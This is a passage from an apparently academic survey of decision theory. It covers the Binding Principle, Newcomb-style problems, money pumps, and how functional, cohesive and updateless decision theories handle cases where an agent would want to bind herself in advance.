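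Arntzenius and colleagues give several reasons for excusing Eve. People make decisions one at a time, so a norm that condemned a whole series of choices while approving each of them could not motivate anybody. They also imagine replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring only about her interests. Advisor 37 knows he can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Every advisor reasons correctly, but Eve loses the Garden because they cannot coordinate.

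An evidential decision theorist in cubicle 37 might recommend refusing because similar advisors will probably do as he does. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, reject this reasoning. They regard the power to bind oneself as a useful ability that a perfectly rational person may lack, and they don't want to redefine "rational" for each new puzzle like Eve's.

### Why the principle favours evidential decision theory

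One-boxers in Newcomb's problem foreseeably end up richer than two-boxers, and evidential decision theorists often use this against causal decision theory. David Lewis called their challenge "why ain'cha rich?" The usual reply is that the predictor rewards irrational behaviour. Meacham finds this unsatisfying, because the reply shows only that causal decision theory is consistent.

Evidential decision theorists also foreseeably do badly in some problems, such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and the baseball series, and this gives causal decision theorists a stronger reply. If each theory makes its followers poorer in some problems, Newcomb's problem alone can't show which is right.

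This reply would be unavailable under the Binding Principle. An evidential decision theorist who can bind herself will do so before she sees the boxes or hears the announcements, and will avoid both losses. A causal decision theorist can't always avoid hers, because the predictor may have made the forecast before she was born.

| Problem | Who does badly without binding | Who still does badly with binding |
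|---|---|---|
| Satan's Apple | Followers of CDT and EDT | Neither |
| The traveller in the desert | Followers of CDT | Neither |
| Transparent boxes | Followers of CDT and EDT | Followers of CDT, if the forecast came too early |
| Baseball bets | Followers of EDT | Neither |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast made before birth | Followers of CDT | Followers of CDT |

The principle also helps CDT, because it excuses the traveller's wasted hours. But it does not excuse the loss that CDT's critics care most about. This is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, especially Arntzenius, who devised the baseball case to answer the complaint about wealth.

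Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, gives another case in which EDT does worse. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and publicly chooses Up or Down. A demon, who has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The demon wants to guess correctly and has already predicted, almost infallibly, what the player would choose after heads and what she would choose after tails. If her choice gives the demon no information, the demon guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

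| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone chooses Up. After tails, an evidential decision theorist expects 34 from Up, because the demon can only guess at random against a player who always chooses Up. She expects 44 from Down, because the demon will have foreseen that choice and will guess tails, so she chooses Down. But the demon can then infer heads from her choice of Up, so she gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall.

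Gallow's version of CDT chooses Up even after tails. Compared with Down, Up is 12 points better if the demon predicted Up and only 4 worse if the demon predicted Down. Someone who follows this version always chooses Up, leaves the demon uncertain and averages 127 points.

Weatherson concludes that comparing the wealth of each theory's followers shows which theory it would have been best to adopt beforehand. He doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is better. Followers of EDT would average more if the prize of 400 were below 60, yet that prize has no bearing on what to do after tails, the only choice on which the two theories differ. A defender of EDT can't coherently rely on comparisons of wealth, since under EDT the value of an act depends on what can still happen.

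The Binding Principle would excuse this loss as well. Before the toss, an evidential decision theorist would give up as many as 85 points to bind herself to Up, because she could then expect 127 instead of 42. So anyone who accepts the principle can't use Weatherson's game to answer the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

Weatherson also discusses an earlier case by Ian Wells, in which a follower of EDT pays to bind herself before a later choice. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, objected that the comparison was unfair because followers of EDT and CDT start with different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer believes the opaque box is full and a two-boxer believes it is empty, so Ahmed's objection would also undermine the original argument against CDT.

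### Whether binding excuses a loss

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. When someone objects that a theory leads Eve to disaster, its defender replies that she would be fine if she could bind herself. But giving her that power adds new acts, which makes it a different problem. How well a theory does in the new problem is no evidence of whether its advice was good in the original one.

Meacham compares the principle to a defence of CDT that relies on *mixed acts*, in which the agent lets a chance device choose for her. If the man in Death in Damascus can toss a coin that Death can't predict, he has a 50% chance of surviving, and his decision need no longer be unstable. Some philosophers therefore say that the instability is no objection to CDT, because it affects only people without such a device. Meacham replies that a man who can outwit Death with a coin is in a very different situation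 from one who can't. Having the coin would be useful, but so would being omniscient, and nobody excuses a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a decision rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. This doesn't help Eve's theory, because some rules avoid her loss without binding. One is his own "cohesive" rule, under which an agent should do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. It permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces. The theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen would require her to stop where she had planned to. Meacham concludes that Eve's loss counts against standard decision theory, though other considerations might outweigh it.

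Arntzenius and colleagues have a good answer that doesn't need the Binding Principle: they can ask Meacham which piece Eve should have refused. Whatever else she did, by refusing any single piece she would have lost that piece and gained nothing. A rule that makes her stop at the hundredth piece would require her to refuse the next one even though she knows it is harmless. Meacham can identify a better series of choices, but not a single choice that Eve got wrong by the causal standard.

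That answer works for Eve because there is little dispute that she should take each piece. It doesn't work for the baseball bets, where the critic says that the evidential decision theorist makes a bad bet every time she backs the Red Sox. Pointing out that she would have backed the Yankees if somebody had bound her doesn't answer that criticism. Eve is excused because there is a good case for each of her choices, and the Binding Principle goes wrong by extending the excuse to agents whose individual choices may be mistaken.

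### Resolute choosers and single moments

McClennen thinks people can often get the benefits of binding themselves without its drawbacks. A resolute chooser sticks to her plan, so she needs no contract or physical restraint. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he applies a similar idea to social rules. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a rule is only a "maxim", so people who follow the theory must settle for a second-best outcome. They would do better if they treated rules as real constraints on what they choose.

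In Newcomb's problem, resolve could save an agent the $300,000 price of the contract described earlier. A causal decision theorist who signs the contract in time to influence the forecast can expect $690,000, while a resolute one-boxer whom the predictor recognises as resolute can expect $990,000. Since both care only about money, the resolute chooser does better by the causal decision theorist's own standard. Resolve would also get Richter's traveller to a tavern four hours earlier. Eve would need more resolve than anyone has, because even a tiny independent chance of lapsing at each piece would get her expelled from the Garden.

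The argument shows that resolve is worth having. To show that keeping to the plan is *rational*, McClennen must also claim that a choice can be right because of the plan it belongs to. Hedden denies this in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012). In his view, an agent's options at any moment are the decisions she can make at that moment. She can't now make next week's decision, so a sequence of acts is never one of her options, and it makes no sense to say she ought or ought not to perform it.

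Hedden uses this view against *money-pump* arguments, which hold that certain preferences are irrational because someone could exploit them for a sure profit. Suppose a woman prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. She starts with one of each. She pays 10 cents to swap her cherry pie for a second blueberry, 10 cents to swap a blueberry for a second apple, and 10 cents to swap an apple for a cherry. She now has the pies she started with and 30 cents less. On this argument, her preferences are irrational because she either refuses a trade she ought to make or makes a series of trades she ought not to make.

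Hedden rejects the last part. He compares the woman at different times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can reach a bad joint result without either being irrational. The case would change if the woman knew she could bind herself, because committing to make no trades would then be a decision she could make now.

Hedden therefore agrees with Arntzenius and colleagues that Eve has done nothing she ought not to do. Unlike them, he leaves open whether the inability to bind oneself is itself a failure of rationality. He also observes that philosophers have been inconsistent, since they commonly treat a predictable loss as proof that circular preferences are irrational, but not as proof that Eve's are. Bartha, Barker and Hájek point out that Eve's preferences have no obvious defect, yet someone could use them to pump money from her. They conclude that if neither binding nor a better account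 of deliberation solves her problem, money-pump arguments are invalid.

Hedden and McClennen may disagree less about what Eve can do than about how to describe it. If her decision at the start reliably determines what she does with every later piece, Hedden can count it as binding. If it doesn't, she has to decide again about each piece, and McClennen has to explain why a plan she is free to drop gives her a reason to refuse something she wants.

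### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed turns the question about sequences into an argument against two-boxing. Two-boxers often say a person shouldn't choose an act if she knows some identifiable alternative would have made her better off. In his 2014 book, Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports applying it to sequences of choices. He then describes *Newcomb Insurance*, a problem in which CDT violates the sequential version. Schwarz sets out the problem in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post on the book.

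The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if and only if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After she has chosen, but before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the predictor foresaw her choice. Betting that the forecast was accurate wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

| Choice and bet | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
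|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

By the time she bets, she is almost certain the predictor was right, so she bets "accurate". She can foresee this when she chooses between the boxes. If she is confident the predictor expected one-boxing, she will expect to win $125 by taking one box and only $25 by taking both. If she is confident it expected two-boxing, she will expect to win $25 by taking both and lose $75 by taking one. CDT therefore seems to allow either choice, as long as she then bets "accurate".

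Taking one box and betting "accurate" pays $50 less than taking both and betting "inaccurate". Taking both and betting "accurate" pays $50 less than taking one and betting "inaccurate". This is true whatever the predictor expected. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theorists can't consistently rely on the principle that supports two-boxing.

Schwarz replies that, under the principle, an agent should choose the best option in her current decision, and that this does not support the sequential version. While she is choosing between the boxes, she can't control her later bet, so she should treat it like somebody else's act. He admits that the result is odd, because CDT's recommendations differ if she makes the two choices together, even though nothing relevant happens between them.

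The "loss" here differs from Eve's, because an agent who takes one box and bets "accurate" will almost certainly get $125. The sequence that supposedly beats it would most likely lose her $25, since the predictor would have foreseen that she would take both boxes. Choosing a whole plan after the predictor has made the forecast wouldn't help her either. Schwarz shows that CDT would then leave her undecided between the two plans that bet "inaccurate". If the predictor can't foresee how she will resolve her indecision, she can expect $75, which is $50 less than she gets by choosing one step at a time. Newcomb Insurance may reveal a tension in the reasons people give for two-boxing, but it doesn't show that causal decision theorists foreseeably end up poorer because they can't bind themselves.

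### Selling boxes to causal decision theorists

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, claims that other sequences do guarantee a loss for CDT agents. He attributes this to how CDT treats evidence. An agent choosing an act ignores what it indicates about things it doesn't affect, but once she has acted, that evidence bears on her next decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, use a similar idea to describe how a seller could profit from CDT agents.

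A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average and he loses $0.25, whereas he would lose nothing by buying neither.

A causal decision theorist still buys one of the two boxes for $1. He knows that the seller put $3 in at least one of them, so the probabilities he assigns to each box containing money must add up to at least 1. He must therefore think at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain $3. He values that box at $1.50 or more and expects a profit of at least $0.50 from buying it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he bought is probably empty.

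Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a guaranteed loss by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead, and he can't commit himself on Monday to declining. He expects to lose $0.25 on the box, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

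Someone who holds Hedden's view, or Schwarz's, could reply to the Monday version that the buyer can't make Tuesday's decision on Monday, and that paying $0.20 is sensible given what he will do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that an evidential decision theorist who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. They still think the case is worse for CDT than the CDT agent's change of mind in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the agent loses control over the forecast between the time she would bind herself and the time she chooses, whereas here the forecast is already fixed on Monday and nothing relevant happens before Tuesday.

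The reply doesn't apply to the original offer, in which the buyer makes only one decision. The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens another objection a causal decision theorist might raise, that no one could predict him well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He then expects to gain at least $0.05 by buying, but on average he loses about $0.05. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

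The buyer could toss a coin to decide which box to buy. Ordinary CDT never gives him a reason to prefer this to choosing a box directly, because he will randomise only when the boxes look equally good. The seller can also discourage it by emptying both boxes if she sees him take out a coin.

Binding would help an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) only if he could do it early enough. Before Sunday's forecast, he would commit himself to buying nothing. By Monday, causal reasoning favours one of the boxes, so he would turn down the $0.20 offer and commit himself to buying that box. He would avoid a certain loss of $0.20 but take on an average loss of $0.25. If the seller relied on facts about him from before his birth, he could never bind himself in time, and CDT would have no excuse even under the Binding Principle.

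Oesterheld and Conitzer consider changing CDT so that an agent follows whatever policy she would have committed to before her first decision. This removes the certain loss on Monday, but it makes the theory's advice depend on trivial choices. Suppose a predictor scans her on Friday and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she decided on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, her first decision came before the scan, so she should take one box. If she made no decision until after the scan, she should take both.

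They think it more promising to let the buyer use a range of probabilities for each box instead of a single estimate. He could then judge each purchase by the least favourable probability in the range and turn down both boxes. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the extra $1,000 is certain. But he would be refusing two $1 boxes while knowing that at least one contains $3, and some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept one of two such complementary bets.

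## How functional decision theory does without binding

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a functional decision theorist, unlike a causal or evidential one, never needs to pay to prevent her own later choices, because she always acts as she would have bound herself to act. If they are right, she gets the benefit of a contract without foreseeing the situation, finding an enforcer, or paying.

### Two separate ideas

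FDT makes two changes to the standard theories, and a philosopher could accept either without the other.

One change is that the agent chooses a policy before updating on her observations. She asks which rule for responding to observations would have been best before she observed anything, then does what that rule assigns to her actual observation. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this can only help, because an agent who selects policies can always choose to respond to each observation as an ordinary agent would, while the best policy is sometimes one that an ordinary agent can't imitate.

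The other change is subjunctive dependence, which lets the forecast vary with the output of the agent's decision function even when she can no longer causally affect the forecast.

The table shows what each change achieves in four problems. In the virus blackmail, a researcher releases a virus only when sure that an AI system will pay to stop it. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher uses the system's original code to predict whether it will pay, and the system can patch itself after the code is stolen.

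| Problem | Policy chosen before updating, with ordinary causation | Forecast varies with the function's output, but the agent updates first | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pays the driver | Keeps the money | Pays the driver |
| Virus blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Retro Blackmail | Pays | Installs the patch, then refuses | Refuses, with or without the patch |

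The first column of results assumes that the agent judges policies from a time before the predictor examined her, so the forecast is an ordinary effect of her policy. If she judges them later, the forecast is already fixed, and thinking in terms of policies gains her nothing. In Retro Blackmail, no time in the system's existence is early enough for its policy to affect the forecast.

Either change is therefore enough for Newcomb's problem. The hitchhiker and the virus blackmail require the first, because an agent who updates already knows that she is safe in the city or that the virus is out. Retro Blackmail requires the second, and also the first if the system has no chance to patch itself.

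### The hitchhiker's calculation

The formulas for CDT and FDT look almost the same. In the notation below, E[U | …] is expected utility on some supposition, "do" marks what the agent imagines changing, x is her observation, P stands for her probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what.

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(act = a), observation = x]

FDT: choose the output a with the highest E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

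In CDT, the agent takes her observation as given when she compares acts, whereas in FDT it only determines which input she is choosing an output for. Her decision function has one output for the input "I have reached the city" and may have others for other inputs. When she compares possible outputs for that input, she doesn't hold fixed that she reached the city.

Suppose the hitchhiker who promised the driver $1,000 has reached the city. She reasons as follows:

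1. She is choosing her function's output for the input "I have reached the city".
2. The driver was judging whether she would pay on arrival, so the driver's verdict depended on the same output.
3. If the output is "pay", the driver believes her with probability 0.99, and her expected loss is $10,990.
4. If the output is "keep the money", the driver leaves her behind with probability 0.99, and her expected loss is $990,000.
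5. The first loss is smaller, so she pays.

The fourth step is the odd one, because she is standing at a cash machine and imagining that she probably dies in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she knows where she is and doesn't believe that paying sends a signal back in time. They liken these imagined scenarios to scratch paper, which she uses to compare outputs and then throws away.

If someone in the desert had offered her an enforceable contract to pay, her expected loss under it would still have been $10,990, so the contract would have been worth nothing to her. A causal or evidential decision theorist would have paid up to $979,010 for it.

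In Newcomb's problem, a functional decision theorist takes only the opaque box, even though she can be almost certain that she will do so and therefore that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines her function returning a different output, which changes the forecast too. However sure she is of the million, she still compares an expected payoff of about $990,000 for taking one box with about $11,000 for taking both.

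The calculation takes one more step when the agent also has a choice on the other branch. In the transparent Newcomb problem, she may see that the larger box is full or that it is empty, and her function has an output for each case. Let q be the probability that she takes both boxes if the larger one is empty. Leaving the $1,000 when she sees the million is worth $990,000 + $10q, and taking it is worth $10,010 + $990q. She leaves the $1,000 whatever q is, because leaving it is always worth at least $979,010 more.

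Choosing outputs one at a time works here, but it may not always be enough. Eve has a separate input for each piece of Satan's apple. If she varies her response to one piece at a time and holds the others fixed, she takes them all, and she would have liked to bind herself. If she chooses a whole policy, she can decide to stop after some large number of pieces, provided she arrives at the same number each time she works it out. Choosing a policy therefore seems to matter in Eve's problem even though she is the only agent, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters only in problems with several agents.

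### The calculation in Retro Blackmail

In Retro Blackmail, the system stands to lose $100 million by paying and $150 million if the virus runs. A causal agent sees no reason to install the patch, because it treats the prediction as fixed. A functional decision theorist considers the patch like this:

1. The system is choosing its function's output for the input "the patch is on offer". The researcher, reading the original code, works out the same output.
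2. If the output is "install", the researcher foresees a system that will refuse and keeps the virus back. The loss is $0.
3. If the output is "decline", and the system would later pay, the researcher foresees that too and releases the virus. The loss is $100 million.
4. The system installs the patch.

The third line assumes that an unpatched system would pay, but a system that follows FDT would not. On the input "the demand has arrived", it compares two more outputs. If the output is "pay", the researcher foresaw payment and released the virus, and the system loses $100 million. If the output is "refuse", the researcher foresaw refusal and there is no virus. The system therefore refuses without the patch. Since it loses $0 with or without the patch, it would not pay even a dollar for it.

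All the value of refusing comes from a scenario in which no demand arrives and the agent never refuses anything. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, argues from this in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT can't be a version of CDT with unusual views about what would happen if the agent acted differently, because on any ordinary reading, if the agent were to refuse, she would refuse. He recommends saying that FDT evaluates the supposition that the theory gives a certain output, rather than the act.

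The method stays the same when the blackmailer is less accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one who demands $1,000 to stop a computer program from publishing a secret, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. An agent who would pay always gets the demand and loses $1,000, while one who would refuse gets it only when the blackmailer makes a mistake, and then loses $1,000,000. If mistakes occur in 0.09% of cases, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100, so she pays. In the virus blackmail, the same comparison favours refusing unless the researcher would release the virus against more than two thirds of those who refuse.

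An agent who refuses demands will occasionally receive one sent by mistake. She still refuses and loses the million, even if she knows about the mistake. A contract to refuse would have cost her the same, so FDT has the disadvantages of binding as well as its benefits.

### Cohesive, updateless and reflexive theories

Other philosophers and writers have reached similar rules by other routes. Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, ranks comprehensive strategies by this formula:

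CoEU(strategy) = the sum, over all possibilities w, of ic(w : strategy) × iu(w)

Here ic stands for the agent's initial credences, or degrees of belief, and iu for her initial utilities. The colon is a placeholder that can be filled in causally or evidentially. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem. In the evidential version, the hitchhiker pays because her initial credences don't include the fact that the driver picked her up.

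Functional decision theory differs from the resolute choice that McClennen defends because the agent needs no earlier plan and no special willpower. She may never have thought about being stranded in a desert before it happened. She still uses what she has learned, because a strategy assigns acts according to her current beliefs, but those beliefs play no part in ranking the strategies.

Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to define the agent's initial credences as the first ones she actually had. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, and he also mentions using the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation. He offers a second formula as well, which uses her present utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been. The two formulas give different results for people whose values change. Someone who at first cared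 only about happiness and now cares only about money should keep promoting happiness under the first formula, but may pursue money under the second.

The causal version of Meacham's theory makes only the first of FDT's two changes, so it still recommends taking both boxes when the forecast came before the agent's birth. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai described on LessWrong in 2009, makes both. As Soares and Fallenstein explain it, the agent selects a mapping from observations to acts and evaluates it with a model of the world that includes the logical and causal effects of her algorithm. It is hard to say exactly how updateless decision theory differs from FDT, because neither has a complete formal definition.

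Soares and Fallenstein credit the second change to Yudkowsky and, independently, to Wolfgang Spohn, who presents his view as a form of causal decision theory. An ordinary decision graph leaves out whatever produces the agent's act. Spohn's *reflexive* graph adds a node for her decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that produce the act. In Newcomb's problem, the decision situation causes both the act and the forecast. An agent who takes this into account can count the million as an effect of being in a decision situation that leads her to take one box.

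Spohn's node represents a person's state of mind at a particular time, whereas the node in FDT represents a timeless mathematical function. The difference would matter if the forecast was made before she was born. Her state of mind can't have caused that forecast, so Spohn's approach seems to give her no reason to take one box. FDT still gives her a reason if the predictor somehow worked out what her function would return.

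### FDT in a mechanised causal graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* expresses both changes in one kind of diagram. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable, called its mechanism, which determines how the first responds to its inputs. The mechanism of the agent's decision is her decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate forecast depends on this rule, not on the decision itself.

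The paper then sorts decision theories by what the agent evaluates and how she imagines it changing.

| What the agent evaluates | By conditioning | By a physical intervention | By a logical intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her decision, given what she has observed | EDT | CDT | "Updateful" FDT |
| Her decision rule, without conditioning on observations | Updateless EDT | Updateless CDT | FDT |

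Two computers that run the same source code and play a prisoner's dilemma against each other illustrate the difference between a physical and a logical intervention. A physical intervention changes the compiled program on one machine, so only that player's policy changes. A logical intervention changes what the source code compiles into everywhere, so both players' policies change.

Updateless CDT takes one box in both the ordinary and the transparent Newcomb problems, but it defects against a twin. Updateful FDT cooperates with the twin and takes one box in the ordinary problem, but it takes both transparent boxes. FDT cooperates with the twin and takes one box in both Newcomb problems. On this reconstruction, FDT's behaviour with transparent boxes comes entirely from updatelessness, and only the twin problem requires logical causation.

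The graphs also show that to act as she would have bound herself to act, the agent must both evaluate her decision rule and stop conditioning on her observation. Talk of "choosing a policy" can hide the second requirement. If she evaluates the rule but still conditions on seeing the million, the forecast remains fixed and she takes both boxes.

### When a functional decision theorist would still bind herself

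An agent who binds herself gains the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy she would otherwise follow. A functional decision theorist already follows the best policy, so she should gain nothing. This reasoning rests on three assumptions, each of which can fail. The first is that other people respond to what she would do, not to the theory she uses. The second is that she will carry out the policy, and will still have her present values when she does. The third is that people respond the same way to a bound agent and an unbound agent with the same policy.

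Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to people she predicts will follow evidential decision theory (EDT). Suppose an agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) can rewrite herself before a 99% accurate mind reader examines her. Switching to EDT raises her chance of the prize from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000 minus whatever she later loses by following EDT. By FDT's own standard, she should switch. She might also arrange to switch back once the mind reader has gone.

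The second assumption fails for anyone who expects to make mistakes. Suppose the hitchhiker thinks there is a 5% chance that she will lose her nerve in the city and keep the money, and the driver is as good at detecting this as at detecting lies. A contract would then save her 5% of $979,010, or about $48,950. Forgetting has a similar effect. In one of Meacham's examples, an agent knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it. No policy can depend on information she has forgotten when she acts, so while she still remembers, she should commit herself to betting on heads.

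A rule that ignores such failures can lead to bad decisions. Meacham concedes that, under cohesive decision theory, the alcoholic in his example should go to the bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though he will probably drink if he goes.

Cases where values change are harder to classify, because FDT helps with some problems of self-control. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone for whom getting fit would be worth $1,000,000, but who has to go to the gym a few dozen times and values each skipped session at $1,000. A causal decision theorist skips today's session, since one visit is neither necessary nor sufficient for the others. A functional decision theorist notices that next week's decision will be just like today's, so she treats them as a single decision. If it takes 40 sessions, going to all of them is worth $960,000 more than never going, so she goes without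 having to bind herself in advance.

That works only if the later decisions come from the same function. In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares model a person who likes smoking and one who doesn't with different functions, because the two assign different utilities to smoking. Changing the output of one function doesn't change the output of the other. By the same reasoning, Ulysses computes one function on the open sea and a different one under the spell of the Sirens. He can't control the second by choosing the output of the first. Once under the spell, he will judge every policy by how much he wants to stay on the island, so he needs the ropes even if he follows FDT all his life.

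The third assumption fails when other people can verify a contract more reliably than they can judge someone's intentions. Suppose the driver correctly judges whether a hitchhiker is lying only 60% of the time but never misreads a signed contract. An unbound hitchhiker who will pay has an expected loss of 0.6 × $1,000 + 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $400,600. If she signs, she loses only $1,000, so the contract is worth $399,600 to her. If the driver can't judge honesty at all and takes only passengers who sign, the contract is worth $999,000. She would pay the driver with or without the contract, so it is valuable to her only because the driver can check it.

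This last exception covers a large share of actual commitments. FDT removes an agent's need to bind herself against her own later reasoning, but it doesn't make that reasoning visible to anyone else. A bank, for example, asks a stranger for collateral because it can't inspect her decision function.

### What counts as a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claims about FDT to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair, in their view, because the predictor responds only to whether she will take one box, however she reaches that decision. The problem in which a mind reader rewards followers of EDT is unfair. They report that they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. As far as they know, FDT is also stable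 in all fair problems, meaning that its followers never want to replace it.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a functional decision theorist and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The functional decision theorist always loses, while followers of CDT and EDT may win. The outcome depends only on what people do, so the informal definition counts the game as fair, though it seems plainly unfair to the functional decision theorist. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with the causal decision theorist's result in a game that punishes acting like a copy of the causal decision theorist. But they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

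The gap affects the claim that functional decision theory (FDT) does without binding. Suppose the game pays $100 to anyone who presses a different button from the copy. Before playing, a functional decision theorist would pay almost $100 to rewrite herself to press the other button, if the copy couldn't do the same. Either this is a fair problem in which she needs binding, or it is unfair for a reason that nobody has stated in general terms. Without an independent definition of fairness, people could call a problem unfair just because FDT does badly in it.

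Schwarz thinks this has already happened. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem itself is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. The problem counts as fair only if "depends" covers the relation between the agent's decision function and the forecast, and the two sides disagree about whether that relation matters. Schwarz concludes that the standard is "tailored to FDT".

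He also offers a problem, *Procreation*, in which he thinks followers of FDT do worse than followers of CDT. A man is sure that having children would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant having no children, he would probably not exist, so under FDT he has them. Suppose a good life is worth 100, a miserable one 20 and non-existence 0. If choosing no children under FDT would leave him only a 10% chance of existing, that choice has an expected value of 10, so he has children and gets 20. A follower of CDT takes his own existence for granted, has no children and gets 100.

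A reader of Schwarz's blog replied that the case is inconsistent if the father's choice is certain to match the son's, because every earlier father would then have had the same reason and no one could have started the line. Schwarz answered that he meant a case where the match is only likely, and that he sees no statistical sense in which FDT does better there. The man feels no need to bind himself, since he is following the best policy by FDT's standard. *Procreation* is therefore compatible with the claim that FDT endorses itself, but it is a reason to doubt that self-endorsement is good evidence for a theory.

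According to Schwarz, one can also build agents who do without binding by leaving CDT in place and changing what they want. A man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit to her has a causal reason to refuse, and blackmailers who know this will avoid him. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that almost never arise.

### Imagining a different output

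FDT's central step is to suppose that the agent's decision function returns different outputs and compare the results. But a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the function in fact returns "pay", supposing that it returns "keep the money" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. Philosophers call such suppositions *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory account of them as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

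They consider whether the agent could avoid the problem by imagining that she used a different function, rather than that her own function gave a different output. But the predictor modelled the function she actually has. For the forecast to change, she must imagine that everyone who models her function gets the other function's results, which is the same impossible supposition.

Their working solution is to assume that the agent already has a graph of what depends on her function, just as CDT assumes that she has a causal graph. She can then apply the formula given earlier to decide what to do. But Pearl's work explains how people can discover causal structure by observation and experiment, and nothing comparable exists for logical structure. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* calls this FDT's "epistemic problem". In principle, one could learn what CDT requires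 by randomly assigning acts to similar agents and recording their payoffs, and what updateless CDT requires by randomly assigning decision rules instead. For FDT, the experiment would have to change what a piece of source code computes everywhere at once, and no one has described how to do that.

Schwarz doubts that the supposition makes sense at all, and he raises several difficulties:

- Mathematicians who suppose something false in order to refute it accept whatever follows, including contradictions. On that model, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.
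- An agent who makes the supposition presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Her degrees of belief then break the laws of probability, and the theorem that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from Joyce to support FDT requires beliefs that obey them.
- If FDT's output for one problem were different, would its outputs for other problems stay the same? If they might not, the theory could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some unrelated problem.

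He also asks why Yudkowsky and Soares need the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who pays, which is an ordinary possibility, since some people are.

In reply to the general worry, Yudkowsky and Soares say that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Functional decision theorists also need only a narrow range of such suppositions, mostly about how a predictor would have responded, and people already handle these fairly well. The comparison suits someone who is still deliberating, because she doesn't yet know what her function returns. It is less helpful for someone who is almost certain that she will pay, because she has to suppose something she believes is mathematically false, whereas no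 one knows whether the conjecture is true.

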